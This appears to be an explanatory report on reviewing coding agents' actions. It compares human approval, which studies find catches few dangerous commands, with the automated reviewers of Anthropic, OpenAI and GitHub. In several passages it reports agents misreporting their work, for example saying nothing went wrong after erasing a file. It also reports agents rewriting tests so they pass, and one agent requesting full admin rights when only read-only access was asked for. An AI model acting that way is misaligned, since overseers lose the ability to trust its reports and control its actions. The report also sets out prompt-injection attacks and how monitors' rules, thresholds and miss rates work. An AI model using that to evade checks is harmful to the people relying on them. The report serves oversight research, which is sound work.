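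Turan then modelled a reviewer who tires. The reviewer judges a set number of cases perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer who starts to tire after 25 cases reaches that floor at the 65th. With this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through when every action was escalated, and 42% when 64% of actions were. A reviewer who could judge 50 cases before tiring did best when the filter escalated 72% of actions, which let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% under full escalation. In the same model, an attacker can exhaust the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one.

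Turan acknowledges that this is a model of reviewers, not a test of them. The model assumes that reliability falls with every extra case, so it is unsurprising that escalating everything can be worse than escalating less. The useful number is C, the point where real reviewers begin to tire, which simulation cannot supply. A company can at least look for signs that its own reviewers have passed that point. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal. If people approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate.

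### Is review worth the delay?

The evidence suggests that human review of agents' work is expensive and slow, though much of that evidence comes from companies that sell a remedy. The MongoDB executive in The Business Times cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish trade article, reports figures from LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams. In LinearB's figures, which cover 2.7 million pull requests, those from agents waited more than five times as long for review as the others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, after the order to double output, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than comparable ones by the same developers.

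The argument for review is that people do stop things when they have time to look. *Who Approved This?* (2026) follows a fintech startup that made approval compulsory for every account, including those its coding agents used. Reviewers then asked for changes on 18 of 344 pull requests (5.2%), up from 2.7%. The median reviewer gave 6.5 approvals per working day, whereas each reviewer in the 50-agent company would have to judge about 180 actions. The startup's sample is small, and a request for changes does not show how closely anyone read.

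Some companies also seem to be reconsidering whether to remove human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August survey in which 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let some changes reach live systems on automated checks alone, or would within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered.

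Whether review is worth the money depends mostly on the size of the possible loss. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, checking all 8,000 actions costs $16,000 a day. If people catch four of the eight harmful ones, each catch costs $4,000, which is far too much to prevent a misnamed file. If people review only the 407 cases the filter sends them, review costs about $813 and catches 3.6 harmful actions, at roughly $226 each. For a single $50,000 payment, a two-minute check costs $2 and pays for itself if it prevents one loss in 25,000 payments. These sums leave out losses from delay and any thefts that checking deters.

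A second layer of review is much harder to justify. In the earlier example with a 30% shared blind spot, the first checker caught 63 errors and the second caught about six more. If both read every case, the second does as much work as the first, so each error it catches takes about ten times as much work, and it adds its own wait. That may be reasonable for a payment the size of Citibank's, but adding a second approver to every agent action would mostly add delay.

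## How often do people catch a dangerous agent action they are asked to approve?

The example of the company with 50 agents relies on the assumption that reviewers catch half of the harmful actions that reach them. An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that this rate is too high. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

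### One dangerous command per session

The experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had by default asked users to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic wanted an automated reviewer to make most of these decisions instead, so it compared the two.

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

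Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers blocked only six that it would have allowed. With so many testers, the 13.6% figure would rarely vary by more than about two percentage points by chance.

If the 50-agent company had reviewers like these, and its filter escalated 90% of harmful actions, the number getting through each day would be

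8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.136) ≈ 7.0,

up from 4.4. Each catch would cost about $830 of reviewers' time instead of $226. A second approver would not rescue the company either. Even if two such reviewers never shared a blind spot, together they would catch about 25% of the harmful actions they saw. It would take 16 of them to match the automated reviewer.

### Fatigue explains only part of the failure

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as requests accumulate, and the fall from 17% to 5% looks like a case of it. But even early in their sessions, before they had much time to tire, the testers were below the 20% floor that Turan's simulated reviewer reached only after tiring.

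If testers had blocked 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 dangerous commands they approved. Shorter sessions or more breaks might have prevented those 36 approvals, but probably not the rest.

Fatigue may not explain the whole decline from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may never have read closely. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command.

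Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, gives an explanation that doesn't depend on tiredness, which he calls normalisation of deviance. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* summarises a June 2026 interview with The Register in which he argued that, for this reason, having a person approve agents' actions "isn't necessarily the gold standard". People take a shortcut, nothing terrible follows, and the shortcut becomes normal. A nurse on her first day in an emergency room responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms she becomes less disciplined and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to decline in the same way, from doing a good job to an okay one and soon a poor one.

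Rest helps with tiredness, but it doesn't break a habit of approving actions without reading them when experience has rewarded that habit. In the 50-agent company, 999 of every 1,000 actions are harmless, so a reviewer who stops reading will almost always approve something harmless. Some of Anthropic's testers may already have had this habit from using coding agents, which would help explain their poor start.

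The Next Web reports no measurements from Amazon to support the argument. The nurse example is a better argument for reducing false alarms than for ignoring alarms altogether. Brandwine is talking about people who answer the same kind of request repeatedly, while a colleague who approves a change at Amazon Web Services probably sees far fewer requests and knows the service. Brandwine would hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, even if nobody approved each step.

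### Would people do better on their own projects?

Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome a low score for human reviewers. It published the result to justify making the automated reviewer the default, and it says in the same announcement that business customers who use the automated reviewer produce about 25% more pull requests. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. It describes the participants as professional testers, but they are called developers in the chart caption, which was reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools. The difference matters because someone who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a dangerous command.

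The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that approving a command could do no real harm. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's worst action may look like a sensible next step.

Approval also fails outside experiments. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that user review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports are in both groups). People seldom publicly report dangerous commands they refused, so these reports cannot show what share people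 catch.

Two smaller experiments found much higher rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people without software backgrounds to approve or block each action an AI assistant took during a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people blocked 59.6% of those seven. Their answers varied widely by action, with about 88% letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some of these approvals probably reflected what people wanted, since a user may welcome a phone call they didn't ask for.

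In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which were unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

Both experiments were short, and a large share of the requests in them were bad. Someone who has just refused three of the last six requests has good reason to read the next one carefully. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts, and the 50-agent company's reviewers would see one in every 1,000 requests if they read everything. Because dangerous requests are also rare in ordinary work, Anthropic's experiment is probably the better guide to routine approvals.

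Asking people less often did not help in Yan's experiment. For a second group of 44 people, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result does not rule out fatigue in longer sessions.

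### Why people refuse plans and approve commands

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the actions are safe. Suppose that one prompt in 100 is dangerous and that reviewers never refuse a safe one. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, one who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, and one who never reads them would approve 100%. A company could hardly tell these three reviewers apart by their approval rates.

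Claude Code can also describe what it intends to do and ask the user to approve the whole plan before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single prompts. A plan usually comes once, at the start, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. Plans also go wrong, or miss the user's intention, often enough to make reading them worthwhile. In the game that Luo and colleagues studied, by contrast, agents gradually began accepting work without reading it, partly because the work was nearly always correct.

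A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection does not mean that they caught a danger. People who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with. A company still needs to check the actions that follow an approved plan, but the checker can compare them with the plan.

Hossain and colleagues tested a version of this idea. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

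Each of four groups of 20 volunteers saw a different amount of this history. The most detailed screen showed a quote of the user's original restriction, the exact action, and one sentence on what the action would do given the earlier steps. This information came from a separate recorder, not from the agent's own account.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
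|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing the exact action cut unsafe approvals by 11.7 percentage points, and adding the restriction and the log cut them by another 10.8. Adding the stated consequence cut them by an estimated 7.9 points more after adjustment, but this might be chance, since the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory. Even with the fullest screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe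 requests and took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. When the danger depended on several earlier steps, the stated consequence helped no more than the log.

*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope of a task before they start. It also hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and leaves this for others to test. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), no earlier study had examined how developers judge individual requests as they arise.

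### From approving to interrupting

As users gain experience, they increasingly skip approval and step in when they see something wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

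Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, not necessarily stopped. The two trends are consistent with this, but they are averages, and the people who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupt. Claude Code also required approval by default, so every user who wanted a different arrangement had to change it. And users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay.

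People interrupt agents for many reasons besides danger. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses independent data, reports that Claude Code users interrupted less often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but objected after about 46% of turns. Most correction therefore comes after the agent has stopped, which is usually soon enough for draft code but may be too late to stop a payment.

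Timing also limits a person's ability to interrupt an agent. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person who is watching can stop a long job that is going wrong, but can hardly stop a deletion that takes a second. On Anthropic's wider service, which other companies use to build agents, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that sorted the data sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

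Anthropic argues from this evidence that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because the rule would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic would benefit if there were no such rule. Its August experiment is decent evidence that routine approvals catch little. But the February study did not measure how many dangerous actions people catch by watching and interrupting, so it cannot show that this protects people better than approving every action.

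### When a person should still approve

Anthropic made automated review the default, but in the same announcement it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. One reason, given in its engineering post, is that the version of the automated reviewer tested there missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Anthropic says switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who already examines every action carefully. The company collected some of the 52 because an employee had refused them, so people do catch such actions, but the collection doesn't measure how many they miss.

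This advice depends on the reviewer being careful, which an approval prompt does not ensure. The evidence favours asking for approval rarely, about actions whose consequences the reviewer can understand and has a reason to care about. Reviewers at the fintech startup that made approval compulsory had only a handful of decisions a day.

Approval may be worth its cost for large payments even when the reviewer misses most of the bad ones. If the clerk catches only 13.6% of bad payments, her $2 check on a $50,000 payment still pays for itself when more than about one payment in 3,400 is bad. If she reviewed commands that could cost the company $50 each, more than about one in 3.4 would have to be bad for the check to pay for itself.

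Willison accepts that constant approval prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would leave fewer actions to approve.

A company that keeps human approval could measure its own catch rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing a real request with a harmless fake of a dangerous one and recording who refuses it. The fakes would also make bad requests more common, which would give reviewers more reason to read the requests.

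## Can a reviewer know enough to judge and still be independent?

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused more unsafe requests when a separate recorder gave them more information about the earlier steps. Most people who approve agents' actions have no such recorder, so they either approve a command they know little about or learn about it from the agent that proposed it.

A bank's checker can usually judge a payment independently. She enters payments herself on other days, so she knows what an ordinary one looks like, and she can open the invoice without asking the maker. Someone approving an agent's fortieth step has often not read the files the agent opened or the output of its earlier commands, and reading them could take as long as doing the task. The agent can summarise them in seconds, but a reviewer who relies on the summary is judging the agent's account of the action,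 so if the agent has misunderstood something, she probably will too.

### What a short command can hide

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to set up a trial copy of her company's invoicing program on a new server. Partway through, she gets a prompt to approve the command "python3 setup.py", with the explanation "Install the packages the program needs". Packages are ready-made code that other people publish. The command runs setup.py, a script (a file of instructions) that she has not opened.

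| What running the script does | What the prompt shows about it | What the engineer would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the packages | The one-line explanation | The packages' names, versions and publishers |
| Connects the trial copy to the live customer database | Nothing | The settings file before and after the change |
| Empties a folder called "temp", where the program keeps unsent invoices | Nothing | The files in the folder, and what the program uses them for |
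| Runs code hidden in one package, which sends the server's access key to a stranger | Nothing | Every file the command reads and every address it contacts |

The explanation is true, and the agent may know nothing about the other three effects. Reading the script would help the engineer understand the effects on the database and the folder, if she knew how the invoicing program worked. It would not reveal the theft, because that code is inside the package. Jing's fingerprint would ensure that the script the engineer approved is the one that runs, but it would not help her understand the script.

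These effects are hypothetical, but the command comes from one of the 290 public reports of agents misusing files that Zhong and colleagues analysed in an April 2026 study. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 came from GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated a way to attack a user through an agent, and 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

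Long commands can be as hard to understand as short ones. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The user can also choose not to be asked about that editing command again.

Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in only 31, so clearer prompts alone would not have reached most of the users whose review failed. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems have a common cause, because people who face hundreds of prompts they cannot interpret will turn prompts off. That is plausible, but the counts do not test it, because there is no comparison group of users with clearer prompts. Reviewers were also only one of several weaknesses, as the model's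 errors contributed to 168 reports and faults in the software around it to 218.

### Relying on the agent's account

An agent's account of its own work is often unreliable. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported that no problems had occurred just after erasing a file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

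In the earlier formula, a checker catches a share (1 − s)d of the maker's errors, where s is the chance that an error falls in a blind spot they share and d is her catch rate for the rest. Reading the agent's summary raises d because she understands more of what she is approving. It also raises s because she will miss whatever the agent left out or got wrong.

Suppose a reviewer who sees only the command catches 20% of harmful actions, slightly more than Anthropic's testers did. With a summary she catches 90% of those it describes properly, but it describes only half of them properly, so she catches 45% overall. The summary is worth having as long as s stays below

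1 − 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

In the cases above, the agent's account was silent or false 79% of the time, which is about the break-even point. But the 20% and 90% are invented. The cases also come from reports of things going wrong, so agents' accounts are probably better in general. If a misaligned or attacker-controlled agent writes the summary, s could approach 1, and the reviewer would then do better with the command alone, even though she understands little of it.

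Developers rely on agents' accounts anyway. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Some judged the finished work by the quality of the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the agent's summary and checked that the work seemed to match it. One developer had reviewed every line of a recently released feature and thought they "looked legit", but lacked the knowledge to judge them because the feature was in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier.

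Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at one large technology company, and most gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports similar habits. Several practitioners skipped the reasoning the agent displayed because it was too long or took too much attention, and only 26.2% reported watching which files the agent read.

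Carefully reading the finished code does not close the gap either. In the invoicing example, neither the deleted invoices nor the stolen key would appear in the code. Yet *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

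Knowing about the dangers in general did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The figures are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all developers.

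### How supervision can weaken the supervisor

A reviewer's knowledge can also shrink over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. The user has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal. She usually sees the agent's recommendation before she has formed a view, and people tend to agree with a recommendation they see first. She also gets less practice as the agent does more of the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the better the machine, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

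Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on users' approvals could create a feedback loop. A tired reviewer quickly approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, and her approval becomes training data that encourages more such summaries. In the formula, d would fall while s rose.

This is a position paper, and much of the research it reviews concerns older automation or AI writing tools. It describes the training loop as a possibility but does not demonstrate it. Some of its evidence on coding agents comes from Dhanorkar's interviews, and Passi co-wrote both papers, so they do not independently support each other.

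The proposals are useful even if the decline turns out to be smaller than Mitchell and colleagues fear. To stay knowledgeable, reviewers would regularly do the underlying work without AI. Agents would finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together. To stay independent, reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Auditors would compare agents' summaries with the raw logs, and nobody who benefits from an output would approve it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, planting errors to test their attention, and ending targets that reward volume.

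Some of these have acknowledged costs. Measuring how closely people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance.

### Who is the second person?

If an agent counts as the maker of a change, the engineer who gave it the task can approve the result and satisfy a two-party rule by herself. This happened at OpenHands, which makes a coding agent. One of its developers, writing as rbren in sebg's thread *AI code review* on the forum Hacker News, recalled that the agent originally owned the pull requests it opened, so the person who had started it could approve and merge them alone. Many of these pull requests also languished because nobody felt responsible for them. The team then made a person the owner of every pull request.

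GitHub has a similar rule for Copilot, its coding agent, which can take a written task, change the code and open a pull request. Many projects on GitHub require a set number of approvals before anyone can merge a change. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count towards that number, so someone else must approve it. The requester can still approve the change, but could not do so during an earlier preview, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*.

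GitHub says the rule keeps required approvals working as projects expect. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each change and the requester as co-author. If a schedule or event starts Copilot, GitHub attributes the work to whoever set up the automation, and that person cannot approve it.

GitHub's rule treats the requester and the agent as one party, which is sensible for most purposes. The requester chose the task and its wording, so an ambiguous instruction may mislead both of them, and a dishonest requester could have asked for a hidden way into the system. But the requester also knows better than anyone what the change is for. The colleague whose approval GitHub requires instead may know little about it, and could learn about it from a description that Copilot wrote.

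The rule also assumes that another person is available. A project with one developer must either find an outside reviewer or stop requiring approvals, and the rule has no effect in projects that don't require them. Administrators can also now let Copilot's separate code reviewer give the other approval instead of a person, though this setting is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

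GitHub sometimes treats Copilot as separate from the person who requested its work. Automated workflows, such as those that test new code, may have access to the project's passwords. For these workflows, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), Copilot is "treated like an outside contributor", and a person must approve them before they run, unless an administrator has turned this off. Anyone with permission to change the project's code can approve them, including the requester, who must already have that permission. GitHub therefore lets the requester check the agent when the danger is that an attacker has hijacked it, but requires someone else to approve a merge, where a careless or dishonest requester is also a danger.

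### What each remedy gives up

Reviewers can look at a command's effects instead of its text. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. In the invoicing example, the engineer would see the altered database setting and a list of the deleted files, and she could refuse to let the agent read the access key. She would not have to rely on the agent's account of what it did, and the agent could not accept its own changes.

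The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and in eight the agents used the record to notice and undo the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so a person would have had to spot them. The engineer gives up knowing what the files were for. She can see from a list that 40 files disappeared from "temp", but not that they were unsent invoices. The record also covers only files, so it doesn't help with a payment or an email.

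People who look at the exact changes also seem to approve actions more carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. This link may exist only because careful people tend to do both.

Tests can be more independent than any reading of the agent's work, if a colleague writes them from the requirements and the agent cannot alter them. Agents must be kept from altering tests because some in Zhong and colleagues' reports rewrote them to pass instead of fixing the program. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code.

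Few tests do that, and a company that relies on them won't know about whatever they leave out. The invoicing program could pass every test while the access key was being sent to a stranger. Tests of a program's behaviour also tend to miss harm that develops more slowly. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code was more repetitive than people's but that reviewers felt better about approving it.

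A reviewer can also start from the original request. Before looking at the agent's work, a colleague would read "set up a trial copy" and write down what she expected to change, such as new packages and one settings file. The live database and the emptied folder would then stand out. A survey suggests that this comparison would find the most common problems. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of respondents said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they had asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

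This reviewer does without what the agent learned during the task. If the new server needed a different database setting, she may object to a correct change until someone explains it, and the explanation will often come from the agent. Her judgment also depends on the request. If the requester was dishonest or asked for the wrong thing, a change that matches the request will still be wrong.

Approving a plan has the opposite weakness, because the reviewer understands the intention but does not see what the agent does. Users reject plans far more often than single commands. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers focused their supervision on planning and drafted plans with the agent's help to find missing details. One said that agents were good at executing but "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Some developers therefore referred back to the plan at each step.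 But one of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees looked only at the plan and the result and did not care what the agent did in between. In the invoicing example, a plan to "install packages and configure the server" would have looked fine.

Plan approval is also not independent if the approver helped write the plan, because she is then reviewing some of her own work and is likely to share the agent's assumptions. A colleague who had no part in the plan could check it, but would know less about why it was written that way.

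For a consequential action, a company could combine two of these remedies by having a colleague write down what the request should change and then read the list of effects. She would be independent of both the requester and the agent, and she would know what had happened. But if each review took ten minutes, the 407 cases a day that the filter escalates in the 50-agent company would take about 68 hours, or 12 people reviewing for six hours each. The company may not want to pay for that, and a second AI system could read all 407 histories in full for much less money.

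## Can a second AI system be the checker?

GitHub's AI code reviewer typically uses $0.25 to $5 of credits per review at its default setting. At those prices, 407 reviews a day would cost about $102 to $2,035, compared with about $4,070 for a colleague who spends ten minutes on each at $60 an hour. The comparison is loose because reading an agent's history is a different job from reviewing code, but the price difference helps explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all now offer a model's approval in place of a person's.

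### Anthropic's auto mode

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to the automated reviewer. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without review, as do actions the user has allowed with a narrow rule. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect those edits later. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

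Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run any code. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and Anthropic says many of these rules in effect allowed any command.

The reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because they might persuade the reviewer to approve something dangerous, and tool output, because prompt injections usually arrive there. Unlike the accounts clerk, the reviewer therefore doesn't see an explanation shaped by hidden text, but it also lacks information it may need. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

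The reviewer has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, running untrusted code, and bypassing review of shared systems. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked it.

The reviewer decides in up to two steps. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt, and reasons at length only if that verdict is to block. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. In the 50-agent company, that is 680 needless blocks a day with the first step alone and 32 with the full process. The second step also releases some dangerous actions, and it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the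 52 real cases of agents exceeding their authority.

A blocked agent is told why and usually tries a safer approach. Claude Code asks a person to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the task if nobody is available. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer's 89% block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those in which people approved actions by hand contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because a model graded the harm and users had chosen auto mode themselves, perhaps for different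 work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied while making the changes. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8% of them.

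Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, to try prompt injections. The firm had prepared the attacks against an older Claude model. None of 720 attempts (ten runs of each of 72 scenarios) succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode or any other safeguard, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks.

Outside evidence is less favourable. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes a security researcher's August 2026 attack on auto mode that worked in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, but the three successes show that a result of zero out of 720 does not mean an attack is impossible.

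### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. It must ask for approval to cross that boundary. With OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. Actions that the sandbox already permits get no review.

OpenAI's reviewing agent reads a shortened history that includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, its relevant tool requests and their output, but not its private reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out where a job number came from, which Anthropic's reviewer cannot. But it also reads text that an attacker or the main agent may have written. When Anthropic tried including this material, its reviewer did worse on cases of agents exceeding their authority, although that does not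 show that OpenAI's would improve without it.

Auto-review should block requests to send private data to untrusted places, search for passwords, weaken security broadly or destroy data irreversibly. After a refusal, the main agent must find a materially safer method or ask the user. Codex halts the current stretch of work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of one exact action, but Auto-review checks it again and can still refuse it.

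*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three, which is consistent with OpenAI's overall figure of about 200 times fewer stops.

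The drop in interruptions is weak evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would cause even fewer. OpenAI estimated Auto-review's approval rate at 99.1% using requests that users had approved, and users approve dangerous requests too. In synthetic tests, which are better evidence, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Across a wider set of injections that included deletion and tampering, it refused 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the extra misses were not serious.

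No independent check of these percentages seems to exist. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. That suggests Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, paid for the test. The test also left out the protections in OpenAI's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version by the time Anthropic published the result.

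### Copilot's approvals

GitHub's Copilot reviewer checks finished changes rather than single commands. A developer can request a review of a pull request, or the project's settings can request one automatically. GitHub says Copilot usually responds in under 30 seconds. It can consult the whole project as well as the changed lines, and it leaves comments ranked by severity and an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve.

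That assessment affects whether anyone can merge the change only if administrators have turned on an option, introduced in September 2026, that lets Copilot's approval count. They can limit the option to certain files, and any later change to the pull request cancels the approval. If a project requires one approval, nobody can merge the change until someone gives it, so Copilot does not need the power to block anything. A person becomes involved if Copilot withholds its approval or if the project requires more approvals than Copilot can give.

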